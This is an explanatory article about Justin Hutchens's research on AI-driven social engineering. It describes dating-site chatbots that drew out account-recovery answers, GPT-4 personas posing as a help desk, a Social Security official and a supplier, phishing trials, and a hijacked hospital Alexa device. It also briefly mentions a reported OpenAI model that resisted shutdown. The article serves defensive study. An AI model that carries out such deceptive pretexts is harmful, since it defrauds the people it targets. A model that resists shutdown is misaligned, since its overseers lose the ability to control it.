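# Justin Hutchens on AI-Enabled Deception and Social Engineering

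## Hutchens's career, early experiments and book

Justin Hutchens, who goes by "Hutch", is an American security researcher. Since about 2014 he has worked on how conversational software can manipulate people into giving up information or access. In his best-known work, the book *The Language of Deception* (2024), he argues that the near-term danger of language models comes from people using them to deceive others at scale. He thinks most talk of machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity rests on a misunderstanding of the technology and distracts from this more likely harm.

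A few terms recur throughout his work. Social engineering is the practice of manipulating people into revealing information or taking an action, usually by deceiving them. The attacker needs only a person with legitimate access who will believe a story, not a flaw in the software. The story and the false identity that goes with it are called the pretext. For example, an attacker might pose as a help-desk worker who needs a password to finish an urgent update. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or fragment of a word, comes next. Software that continues text well enough can also hold a conversation, write code and follow instructions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought such models to the general public.

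### From philosophy to penetration testing

In ITSPmagazine's *Introducing 'Cyber Cognition Podcast'* (2023), Hutchens recalls studying philosophy at the University of Houston while working nights as a customer service manager at Walmart. A regular customer noticed his symbolic logic textbook and rewrote one of its exercises as computer code to show him that he was more or less programming already. Hutchens moved to the help desk of an early fibre-optic company that sold television, internet and telephone service. When the company went out of business, nearly a hundred people were looking for similar local jobs, and Hutchens, who had no degree, joined the US Air Force.

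He served five years there, in cyber warfare, threat intelligence and vulnerability management. He then went into private consulting as a penetration tester, attacking organisations' systems at their request to find weaknesses before criminals do. He next moved into research and development, and later joined Trace3, a technology consultancy, as Innovation Principal. In CyberArk's *Adversarial AI's Advance* (2024), a podcast interview, he describes the job as tracking venture capital in business technology, working out which trends it points to, and advising clients accordingly. A 2025 conference biography, *Justin Hutchens*, still lists him as Innovation Principal.

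Hutchens became interested in artificial intelligence well over a decade ago, when he started building programs to trade shares automatically. He was convinced, as he puts it in BarCode's *Hutch* (2024), that he would be "the guy to beat the markets". He found it extremely hard to get an edge, but he learned the standard machine-learning methods of the day and soon began to wonder how an attacker could use them.

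Hutchens's years in penetration testing matter when weighing his evidence. Penetration testers prove that an attack is possible by carrying it out, but that is a poor way to establish how often it would work, on whom, or whether it beats older methods. Nearly everything Hutchens has built is this kind of proof. The one partial exception is his earliest experiment, which he ran on real strangers and for which he gives a success rate.

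### The lost Gmail account

Hutchens traces that experiment to something that happened to him in 2004. He tells the story in ITSPmagazine's *Book*, an interview recorded in 2023, the week after the book came out. He was in his last year of high school and had an account on Gmail, Google's new email service, which was then invitation-only. He bragged about having it. At a party, the girl he was dating got him talking about the pets they had each grown up with, and the next day he could not log in to his account.

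Hutchens took some time to work out what had happened. Email services then let users reset a forgotten password by answering a personal question chosen in advance, and his asked for the name of his first pet. She had steered the conversation until he told her. He thinks he may have been the first person ever to have a Gmail account hacked, though this can't be verified. He already wrote scripts and had broken into a few systems himself, but he had not realized that an attacker could get in by exploiting him, without any technical flaw.

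In his professional work, Hutchens repeatedly found that manipulating people was the most effective way into a system, but it was slow. He told CyberArk that an automated script can send hundreds of thousands of packets to hundreds of servers within seconds, whereas a social engineer has to build rapport with a person before there is any trust to exploit. About ten years after the party, he began to ask whether software could hold the conversations instead.

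### The dating-site chatbots

He tried it on dating sites, a choice that followed from the Gmail story. He had not become suspicious at the party because people who are getting to know each other routinely ask about pets and childhood homes. Those questions are just as normal on a dating site, so the setting provides most of the pretext for asking them.

Hutchens has described in several interviews how the system worked. He wrote software around the simple chatbots then available and deployed many copies of it on free dating platforms. Each copy held its own conversation with whoever answered. At a random point in the small talk, it asked a common account-recovery question, such as the name of the person's first pet, the street where they grew up, their mother's maiden name, or their high school mascot. A correct answer could be as useful as a password because few services at the time used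 multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

Hutchens calls the chatbots primitive and rule-based, and none of them used a modern language model. A person writes the patterns and replies for such a program beforehand, and the program answers each message with the reply attached to the closest pattern. He considers the result about as good as Cleverbot, a web chatbot whose name he finds misleading, and concedes that any long conversation would have revealed that it was a machine.

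Hutchens presented the work on 16 October 2016 in a twenty-minute slot at ToorCon, a hacker conference in San Diego. The title, *OkStupid and Plenty of Phish* (2016), played on the dating services OkCupid and Plenty of Fish. The abstract covers more than his later retellings. It describes chatbots that spread malware, run phishing attacks and get into private corporate networks, as well as methods for finding the employees of a particular company or government agency on dating platforms. The techniques it describes combine approximate text matching, rules of thumb and some machine learning. It does not mention recovery questions or report any results.

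Hutchens gave these results from memory, at least seven years after the talk. He told ITSPmagazine that the chatbots succeeded "about 5 percent of the time". He gave BarCode the same figure and added that it applied to short conversations of "maybe 10 to 20 interactions". In April 2024, he told CyberArk that the rate was "generally less than five percent". Hutchens says he also released a research paper, but a search found neither the paper nor the slides.

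Without them the figure is hard to interpret. The number of people in the experiment is unknown, apart from a passing reference to "thousands of people". If it was thousands, chance error is a minor worry, since a 5 percent rate among 2,000 people is accurate to about one percentage point either way. The larger uncertainty is what he counted. A 5 percent success rate would be remarkable among everyone the chatbots contacted, but much less so among those who stayed for ten or more exchanges, because the people who noticed something odd would already have left. It is also unclear whether a success meant that someone answered the question, answered it truthfully, or gave an answer that would have given access to an account. An attacker who learns the name of a stranger's first pet still has to find an account the stranger holds that uses that security question.

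Hutchens himself switches between these meanings. He multiplies 5 percent by thousands of conversations a day and gets hundreds of "possible credentials" in one interview and hundreds of "compromised accounts" in another. The multiplication is correct, since 4,000 conversations a day at 5 percent would yield 200 answers. But he is describing what a fully automated system could do, and he does not claim to have broken into anyone's account.

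An outside source makes Hutchens's figure of one disclosure in twenty at least believable. In George Mason University's *Cybercrime Researcher Cautions Dating Sites* (2014), a security researcher named McCoy explains that spammers do better on membership sites, where users feel they are somewhere familiar and pay more attention to messages. He estimated that spammers need hundreds of thousands of emails to get one click, or about a thousand messages on Twitter, and he expected dating sites to do better still. Hutchens's rate is far above both, but it measures something different, since McCoy was counting clicks on single unsolicited messages and Hutchens was counting people who had chosen to chat. The comparison fits Hutchens's own explanation that such poor software worked at all because people want to make a connection and are therefore willing to believe the conversation is real.

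Hutchens ran his early chatbot experiments on people who had not consented, which he now says was "probably not the right thing to do". When he returned to the idea with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, he built new systems but did not release them on the public. That was the better decision ethically, but it weakens his argument, because his only success rate from unsuspecting people comes from the crude chatbots of the 2010s.

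### *The Language of Deception*

Hutchens set the subject aside for some years after the dating-site project, apart from a pandemic-era demonstration on Amazon's Alexa devices in hospitals. GPT-3 revived his interest, and ChatGPT then turned the niche topic into a widely discussed one. He spent the first part of 2023 writing, with a self-imposed quota of at least 900 words a day.

Sources disagree about when the book was published. Hutchens described it as newly released in the 2023 interview, and Samad (2024), in *Review*, also dates it to 2023, but the German site of the publisher, Wiley, lists January 2024. The book may have been released in late 2023 and given a later catalogue date in Germany.

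The book runs to 400 pages, with eleven chapters and seven appendices, and the chapters follow the order of his argument. He opens with "artificial social intelligence", meaning software that can handle a social situation effectively whether or not it feels anything. The next two chapters cover the psychology and then the history of social engineering, and another covers the history of language modelling. He then discusses consciousness and sentience, followed by the imitation game, the mathematician Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The chapters on weapons follow, covering first social manipulation, then hacking and other technical uses, then images, voice and video. The last two chapters discuss the future and remedies.

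The first chapter with "weaponizing" in its title begins more than halfway through the main text. The chapter on remedies is the shortest of the eleven, at twelve pages, but in it Hutchens gives separate advice to individuals, organisations defending their networks, and companies that build or adopt AI.

Hutchens wrote the book's main text as a narrative for general readers because he reasoned that fraud will reach people who have no connection with technology. The appendices are for engineers and contain what he calls "the receipts", the technical detail and working code for his demonstrations, from automating bots to having a language model direct an intrusion. He has also published the code online, so anyone can check that the demonstrations run, which isn't possible for the dating-site chatbots. But publishing working attacks, as penetration testers habitually do, also makes them available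 to the people he is warning about.

ICT in Education, which reviewed the book for teachers, calls it "highly readable" and mentions deformed hands, one of the signs Hutchens gives readers for recognizing computer-generated pictures. But by April 2024 he was telling CyberArk that the best image generators no longer produced contorted fingers, and that no one should rely on such flaws because they may disappear within a year.

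### Sociosploit and Cyber Cognition

Hutchens also runs Sociosploit, a research blog about what he calls exploitation opportunities on the social web. Its stated premise is that "most people do not understand technology." Attackers can exploit the gap between what a device does and what its user believes it does, and the blog uses both technical hacking and social psychology to study that gap.

His podcast, Cyber Cognition, began in 2023 on the ITSPmagazine network and covers artificial intelligence and its effects on society. The first episode was about the ELIZA effect, named after a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s from a small set of rules. People who used ELIZA tended to feel that it was more than a mechanism. In the launch interview with ITSPmagazine, Hutchens argues that today's systems still follow rules, but that programmers now write software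 that derives the rules from data. He expects people to fall for the imitation far more readily now that it is much better. He also argues that everyday words such as "knows" and "thinks" make the problem worse when applied to a machine, because they suggest that there is more inside it than there is.

He was less absolute by the end of the year. Discussing the book, he still called a language model an autocomplete engine, but said that "something akin to" an understanding of the logical relations between words emerges when such a complex system becomes good enough at prediction.

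For the second episode, he planned a comparison with the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets. He argues that workers and businesses that decline to use AI fall behind those that use it, so each has reason to adopt it whatever they think of the result, and people end up handing over more and more of their thinking. He applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI development, which he would support if he trusted everyone to keep to it. Because he does not, he prefers wide access to the technology, as a lesser evil than control by a few companies or governments.

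Len Noe joined as permanent co-host around the time the book came out. Noe works for CyberArk, an identity-security company, and has eleven microchips implanted in his body. The programme widened to cover transhumanism and the future of technology. The later series, The Cyber Cognition Podcast (2024), has ten episodes. Deception remains a regular subject. In *Deep Fakes and Digital Deception*, the hosts and their guests discuss mental habits that might protect people from fabricated media. In *SORA 2*, Hutchens and Noe discuss an OpenAI video generator, including how realistic fakes give plausible deniability to anyone caught on camera.

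Other episodes cover the questions that Hutchens treats as a distraction in his book. In one, he and a guest, Jeremie Harris, discuss whether AI could become conscious. In another, *Bots Behaving Badly*, the hosts review research on whether advanced models do what their developers intend, including a report of an OpenAI model that resisted shutdown.

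## How language models remove the labour limit on social engineering

The dating-site chatbots were Hutchens's first attempt at a problem he knew from penetration testing: manipulating people works well but takes a long time. His central argument is that language models now solve this problem for anyone, including criminals. It runs as follows:

1. Manipulating someone who has access to a system is often more effective than attacking the system itself.
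2. Each attempt takes up a person's time, and only so many people are willing to do the work, so there has been a limit on how much of it goes on.
3. A language model can hold the conversation instead.
4. The number of attacks will therefore grow with the computing power that attackers can pay for.

Hutchens bases the claim that manipulation works better mainly on his own experience, but some outside evidence also suggests it. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link or hand over information, and spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites the security company Barracuda Networks, which linked spear phishing to 66 percent of data breaches even though it made up only 0.1 percent of phishing emails. Those figures also fit the idea that labour is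 the limit, since tailoring messages by hand is slow.

In the book, Hutchens writes that "the era when machines will hack humans is upon us." He explained to CyberArk that people hack a web server by learning the protocol machines use to communicate and manipulating it directly. Software can now use the language people use to communicate, and get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. The analogy is limited because a protocol flaw can usually be exploited on every machine that has it, whereas an attack by conversation works on some people and not others. Much of the argument therefore depends on how often these attacks succeed.

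Sean Martin, who interviewed Hutchens for ITSPmagazine, questioned whether it matters if a person or a machine tricks you out of your credit card number. Hutchens agreed that it makes no difference to the individual victim, but said that machines can do it in greater volume. Few people are willing to take part in fraud, and scam operations often find their callers by exploiting people in poor countries who are in bad situations. An attacker with a language model needs no accomplices and can keep expanding as long as he can pay for the computing.

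### Three scenarios with GPT-4

Hutchens built three systems on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to show that a model could hold the conversation with a target. The first posed as a help-desk worker who needed the target's password for a critical update. The second posed as an official of the US Social Security Administration. It told people that criminals had obtained their Social Security number, which Americans use as a general proof of identity, and offered free credit monitoring if they confirmed the number. The third posed as an employee of a supplier and asked the target's company to send its payments to a new bank account.

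Each system needed an identity, a goal and some facts about the target, which other software could collect from social media profiles. The model then worked out what to say. Hutchens told BarCode that the systems often used techniques that human social engineers rely on, although nobody had instructed them to. They appealed to authority, for example by claiming that management was behind the request. They also used reciprocity, being friendly and helpful so that the target would feel inclined to return the favour.

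Hutchens thinks training partly explains this social skill. Developers have people rate a model's replies and then adjust the model towards the replies the raters prefer, which also makes it better at building rapport. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop any of the three systems. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) that such safeguards are hard to design because a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

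Hutchens had tried the same scenarios earlier with GPT-3, which was much harder to use because it only continued whatever text it received. To make it act as a help-desk worker, he had to invent the first part of a conversation in which the worker was already asking for a password. Later models follow instructions, so the user can just tell them who to be and what to achieve. Companies wanted this feature for ordinary uses such as customer service, but it also means that an attacker needs much less skill.

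Hutchens presented this work at the 2023 RSA Conference, a large security industry event. The title, *CatPhish Automation*, plays on "catfishing", the use of a false identity online. In a preview of the talk, ITSPmagazine's *Ethical Dilemmas in the Age of AI* (2023), he said he hoped it would get organisations to start thinking about defences. He also said that such a system could work over any text channel, including text messages, email, social networks and workplace chat. In the Phillip Wylie Show's *Justin "Hutch" Hutchens*, he said that an attacker already inside a company's network might even start a conversation on Teams or Slack.

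The demonstrations show that a model can produce these conversations, but not how many people would comply.

### What 2,000 conversations a day might yield

Hutchens's main argument is that a poor success rate matters much less when another attempt costs almost nothing. Suppose an attacker runs 2,000 conversations a day at ten cents each in computing. If 5 percent produce an answer, the rate Hutchens remembers from the dating sites, the attacker gets 100 answers a day at $2 each. At 0.5 percent, the attacker gets 10 answers at $20 each, but could still get 100 by running 20,000 conversations. If a worker could handle 25 conversations a day, even the original 2,000 would take 80 workers.

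But the attacker makes money only if an answer leads to a theft. Suppose one answer in ten gets the attacker into an account, and he manages to steal from one in ten of those accounts. He would then make one theft a day at the higher rate and one every ten days at the lower rate, where he would spend $2,000 on conversations for each theft.

He also needs profiles for these conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports that scammers often set up dating and social media profiles with identities that cost $70 to $100. If a platform closed each profile after 100 conversations, our attacker would use up 20 profiles a day, which would cost $1,400 to $2,000, or seven to ten times his computing bill. His volume would then depend mostly on how quickly platforms catch fake profiles. Real scammers reduce the risk of being caught by moving promising targets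 to encrypted messaging apps.

Multi-factor authentication has made the answers to recovery questions much less useful to attackers than they were in the 2010s. It also helps against the fake help desk, because a password alone is no longer enough. However, an attacker already talking to someone can ask for the login code too. It does nothing against the fake supplier, because an employee authorised to make payments sends the money himself.

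Even when a language model reduces the labour of conversation, the attacker still has to do the work of getting the money out. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that criminals may steal millions of passwords, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage "mules", people who pass the money on. The attacker gains nothing from this work unless he can make the transfer irreversible.

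### Why scammers look for gullible people

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why scammers kept sending far-fetched stories about West African fortunes that most people found comical. Sending an email takes almost no effort, but every reply leads to a long exchange, which is wasted if the person never pays. An absurd story puts off all but the most gullible people, so those who reply are the ones most likely to pay.

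He puts this in mathematical terms. Let *C* be the cost of attacking one person, *G* the net gain from a person who pays, and *d* the share of the population who would pay. Attacking everyone is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

Suppose a successful scam brings in $2,000. If each conversation takes $20 of labour, attacking everyone is worthwhile only if at least about one person in 100 would pay. If each conversation costs ten cents, one in 20,000 is enough. The scammer then has much less need to filter people and can tell everyone a plausible story.

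Herley also considers attackers who cannot profit from attacking everyone. They rank people by how promising they look and work down the list until the next person isn't worth the cost. In one example, one person in ten would pay and the gain is nine times the cost. The attacker does best by pursuing 81.8 percent of those who would pay and 18.2 percent of those who wouldn't. If only one person in 100 would pay, he has to stop much higher up the list. The stopping point depends on (1 − *d*)/*d* × *C*/*G*, where *d* is the share of people who would pay, *C* is the cost of each attack and *G* is the gain from a successful one. An elevenfold cut in cost would therefore let him pursue the same percentages as before. Lowering the cost of conversation exposes people who used to be safe because they weren't worth a scammer's time.

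This complicates Hutchens's remark to CyberArk that the days of the misspelled "Nigerian prince" email are over. He means that models write fluently. But if Herley is right, the scammers benefited from looking ridiculous, so better grammar alone would give them no reason to stop, while conversations that took less labour would.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley gives no data on which emails succeed. The absurd ones may come from beginners who copy an old formula and mostly fail. The evidence is better for his more general point that scammers filter people to save labour. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that romance scammers quickly drop anyone who has little money, rarely replies or keeps expressing doubts, because winning a person's trust takes weeks.

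### What trials have shown

Heiding and colleagues tested automated spear phishing on 101 people, whom they recruited mostly around universities and told to expect targeted marketing emails. Their software searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email from it. They randomly divided the participants into four groups. The share who clicked the link was 12 percent for ordinary phishing emails, 54 percent for an email by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated emails, and 56 percent for automated emails that a person had checked. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

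The equal scores for the human experts and the software are weaker evidence than they look. Each group had only about 25 people, so each 54 percent score has a margin of error of nearly 20 points. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the software wrote a separate one for each person.

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its security training. This time people did clearly better than the software. When a researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets, 24.2 percent of the recipients clicked. The automated spear phishing emails got 10.0 percent, and generic emails got about 4 percent whether a person or a model had written them. Lower rates than in Heiding's trial were to be expected, because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and the researchers used freely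 available models that they could run themselves. They also arranged for the spam filter to let their messages through, so the test doesn't show how many would normally arrive.

These results support Hutchens, even though the automated emails were less than half as likely to get a click. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes per click. The automated emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. An attacker who cares about the total number of clicks would therefore choose the software.

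Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, and that an attacker would need between 2,859 and 54,123 targets to recover the cost of building the system. They had no good data on how often a click on a phishing link leads to a theft, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, between 0.6 and 7.9 percent. They say their profit estimates are probably too high because they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. Herley thought attackers could not easily automate this work.

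Measuring clicks also leaves out conversation, which is Hutchens's main worry. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues came closer to his scenarios. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, some ordinary and some instructed to draw out personal information. More than 90 percent of those who talked to the malicious chatbots disclosed something, compared with 24 percent of those who received a form asking for similar details.

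One group of chatbots used reciprocity, which Hutchens's systems had adopted without instruction. They offered sympathy and told short stories about other people's experiences. These chatbots collected less information than those that simply asked, but people saw them as less of a privacy risk and lied to them less. Of the 40 cases of false information the researchers confirmed, 10 percent came from conversations with the reciprocal chatbots and 40 percent from conversations with the direct ones. An attacker might well prefer fewer but more truthful answers. But the participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and they most often gave away their age, hobbies and country, which few criminals could do much with.

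In a longer test of deception by Gressel and colleagues, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners for a week. They believed both were human, but one was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46 percent (about ten people) and the human partners 18 percent (about four). Participants also reported trusting the model more. The partners recommended different apps, which may have affected the result, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers.

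The experiment also took a good deal of engineering, although Hutchens told ITSPmagazine that it is "trivial" to deploy a language model as a person. Gressel and colleagues found that connecting a model to a messaging app was not enough, and had to build separate components for memory, timing and restarting lapsed conversations. Once someone has built such a system, however, running another copy is cheap. Newer models are also considerably more capable than those in these trials.

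### What criminals are doing

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance scams. Most were low-level workers, and traffickers had forced many of them into the job. The scammers win a victim's trust over weeks of messages and then push a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff found victims and chatted with them. Hutchens expects machines to take over this scripted, text-based labour.

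So far, scam operations have mostly used language models to help workers rather than replace them. All 34 people interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Some operations were testing ways for one worker to chat with several victims at once. Nobody reported a fully automated scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

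The syndicates had already got around the shortage of willing criminals by forcing unwilling people to do the work. This is a serious problem for the claim that the shortage holds fraud back. Falling model prices and police raids on the compounds may still push the syndicates towards automation, as the researchers expect. Even then, the researchers think a person will handle the final stage, when the victim hands over the money. Insiders said syndicates give this stage only to their most skilled staff, since a mistake could waste weeks of work.

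Crime statistics do not establish how much difference the models have made. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that phishing complaints rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to about 300,000 in 2023. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and the totals do not show whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

The most striking crime Hutchens describes took place at the Hong Kong office of a multinational company. He told CyberArk in 2024 that an employee joined a video call in which several apparent colleagues told him to transfer the equivalent of $25 million. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, a computer-generated imitation of a real person. The case shows how convincing AI deception can be, but it is not an example of the scaling Hutchens predicts. It was a single elaborate attack, and with $25 million at stake, criminals could have afforded a great deal of human labour.

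### Hutchens's advice

Hutchens told CyberArk that he doesn't answer the phone unless he knows who is calling, and that he assumes the worst about any email from an unfamiliar source. He also recommends freezing your credit with each of the credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's borrowing. He thinks people can no longer realistically keep their Social Security numbers secret, because some company that holds them will eventually suffer a breach. A freeze makes a stolen number less useful, since nobody can open a new line of credit until the owner lifts the freeze. This is a good defence against the fake Social Security official, but it won't protect someone who has been persuaded to send money himself.

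He advises employers to replace the annual click-through course with training that reflects what attackers can now do. It should teach employees to ask where a message came from and what it is meant to get them to do, rather than look for spelling mistakes. They should also know that a long, friendly exchange may have no person at the other end. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of Czybik's team work, also recommends including personalised attacks in training, and says organisations should assume some accounts will be compromised and plan ahead to limit the damage. The university trial supports that assumption, since a tenth of the staff clicked on the automated spear phishing emails despite receiving training material and a warning shortly beforehand.

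Hutchens also wants defenders to get the basics of security right and to use AI to handle the larger number of attacks. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, a filter that wrongly flagged one in ten would still have about a 15 percent chance of getting them all right.

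Friendly conversation is harder to screen. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial moderation tools on 250 simulated romance scams, and the tools correctly identified none of them. Each message looked harmless on its own, so the researchers suggest that filters should examine how a whole conversation develops. For a request like the fake supplier's, the language models that Heiding and colleagues tested recommended a simpler step, which was to check it through a second channel before acting on it.

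## Human-seeming machines, disinformation and the loss of trust

Friendly conversation is hard to screen because it seems to come from a person who means well. Hutchens calls this impression the "semblance of sentience", meaning that the machine appears to have feelings and awareness, whether or not it does. Samad considers this the novel part of the book because most warnings about AI concern what machines might become, while Hutchens worries about what people already believe they are.

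### The sentience scare

Hutchens uses the term "sentience scare" for the fear that AI will become conscious, put its own interests above humanity's and try to destroy us. He rejects this fear because of how language models work, though he says in the book's fifth chapter, *Consciousness, Sentience, and Understanding*, that we shouldn't dismiss it just because it resembles science fiction.

When a model trained to predict text writes that it feels lonely, it draws on patterns in what people have written about loneliness. The sixth chapter, *The Imitation Game*, calls the result "a complex and magnificent illusion".

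Hutchens is less certain about machine consciousness than the word "illusion" suggests. He told BarCode that today's systems are probably nowhere near conscious, but nobody has an accepted way to tell. We can't measure subjective experience even in humans, and whether a machine could have it depends partly on one's view of what a mind is.

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) examines the inference from "autocomplete" to "not sentient". He separates what a system is trained to do from what it does once trained. Evolution selects only for reproductive fitness, yet it produced animals that can see and fly. Similarly, the best way to predict text about the New York subway may be to build an internal model of the subway. He cites an experiment in which a language model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello seems to have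 formed a representation of the board. So we can't determine what goes on inside a model just from the fact that it learned by predicting text. Hutchens himself concedes that prediction gives rise to some grasp of logical relations, which supports this conclusion.

Chalmers still thinks the models of the time were probably not conscious, but for other reasons. He lists six things that consciousness might require and that those models arguably lacked: biology, senses and a body, a model of oneself, feedback loops in processing, a central "workspace" that shares information across the system, and unified goals. If each had a one-in-three chance of being necessary, and the six were independent, the chance that none is necessary would be (2/3)⁶, or about 9 percent. They aren't independent, and he warns against taking the number seriously, but he puts the chance that those models were conscious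 somewhere under 10 percent. For more capable successors within a decade, he thinks 25 percent or more would be reasonable.

Chalmers, like Hutchens, gives little weight to claims of sentience from a system trained on huge amounts of human talk about consciousness. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, concluded that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, largely because its replies said it was. Chalmers notes that when someone put Lemoine's question to GPT-3 with the word "not" added, the model sometimes generated a reply agreeing that it was not sentient.

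Later work hasn't settled the matter. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined several competing theories and found that the evidence was against consciousness in 2024 language models, but not decisively. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) claims to prove that language models are not conscious. In principle, a giant lookup table could reproduce every output of a fixed model, and the proof assumes that such a table is not conscious. If a theory says the model is conscious but the table is not, the paper considers it refuted, because the two behave identically. If a theory says both are conscious, the paper considers it trivial. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on a system's inner workings, and not just its outputs, will object that a theory can treat the model and the table differently without being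 refuted.

Hutchens doesn't need to win the argument over machine sentience, because someone who reads out a login code to a fake help desk loses the account whether or not the software is conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, likewise calls the debate over real consciousness a distraction from the illusion of it in *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (Suleyman, 2025). But his main worry is that people will campaign for AI rights, while Hutchens's is that criminals will exploit people. Rejecting the sentience scare also doesn't rule out every danger from the machines themselves, since software could act against its developers' wishes without being conscious.

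### From imitation to trust

Hutchens explains how a model gains someone's trust, starting with its training text. In that text people comfort friends, flirt, apologise and make small talk, and a model that predicts it well can produce the right response at the right moment. Feedback from human raters then makes the model warmer and more attentive. Its developers may want only a pleasant assistant, but an attacker can give it a false identity. The target feels a rapport with it and treats its request for information as coming from someone friendly.

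The trials by Gressel and Zhan and their colleagues support most of this, but the last step is less reliable. Rapport seems to make people less wary and more truthful without always making them disclose more.

AI companions, which people use for friendship or romance, show that a machine can seem human even to someone who knows it is a machine. Hutchens told BarCode that he was already seeing ads for AI girlfriends on Facebook, and reasoned that nobody would pay for the ads unless people were using the products. He mentioned former Google executive Mo Gawdat's view that a machine may be better than nothing for someone who can't find connection elsewhere. Hutchens's own "gut reaction" was that it isn't healthy. He said that young people's relationships were "plummeting", but gave no figures and no evidence that companions were to blame. Lonely people may be more likely to seek them out.

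### Natural Turing tests

Alan Turing meant his imitation game as a deliberate experiment. Hutchens points out that people now have to tell a person from a machine whenever a stranger sends them a message, and he calls these cases "natural Turing tests". The anthropologist Samuel Gerald Collins has reached a similar view from Reddit discussions about AI. In *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026), he describes judging whether a person or a machine made something as "an everyday condition for many of us".

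Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the best-known modern version of the formal test. They released their study in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the study in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online platform. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then said which was the person.

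Judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, as the human 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the humans.

Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36 percent and LLaMa's to 38 percent. Hutchens's fake help-desk worker also had an assigned identity, and any attacker would supply one, so the scores with the persona are more relevant to fraud.

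More time didn't help the judges much. In a repeat with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats, they picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time and LLaMa 56 percent. Most judges relied on small talk, and took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that the students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about campus life.

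Local knowledge did not reliably protect against deception in Finland. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in which researchers predicted that the Finnish language and culture would give a model away. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. That is close to guessing, but 36 games are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the judges.

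Speech has been harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners classified recorded dialogues correctly 73 percent of the time overall, and 84 percent when one of the speakers was a machine. The researchers also tested nine AI models as judges. The models averaged 45 percent, and the best reached 63 percent, so at the time people could not simply rely on software to make the judgment for them.

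Hutchens was somewhat ahead of this evidence when he told BarCode that models were "in every way indistinguishable" from people in social interaction. GPT-4 was the leading system at the time, and Jones and Bergen's judges later picked GPT-4o, a newer model, over a real person only 21 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, slightly more often, at 23 percent. But ELIZA's score also helps explain how the dating-site chatbots could have worked, because the judges were fooled even though they knew that one of their two conversation partners was a machine, and people on a dating site have no such warning.

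He also overstated bots' share of internet traffic. In 2023, Hutchens said that Imperva, a security company sponsoring the podcast he was on, had found "significantly more" bot traffic than human traffic. Imperva's figure for 2022 was 47 percent, and it did not report a bot majority until 2024, at 51 percent. Much bot traffic comes from programs that index or copy web pages, so these figures don't show how often a stranger in a conversation is a machine.

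### Disembodiment attacks

Sometimes the target knows that he is talking to a machine but is mistaken about who controls it. Hutchens argues that people think of a mind as belonging to one body. A friend's mind will never turn up in someone else's body, so we recognise the body and trust the mind. That habit fails with machines because someone can replace the software while the device looks the same. He calls this a disembodiment attack.

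Hutchens demonstrated an attack on a voice assistant in 2021 at DEF CON 29, a large hacker conference, in a talk called "Alexa, Have You Been Compromised?" During the COVID-19 pandemic, some hospitals had put Amazon's Alexa voice devices in patients' rooms as an alternative to the nurse call button. He says his team could change what such a device did with less than a minute of physical access, which any patient or visitor would have. If a patient then asked it to tell the nurse he needed medicine, it replied that it had to verify his identity, asked for his name and Social Security number, and sent the answers to the attacker's server.

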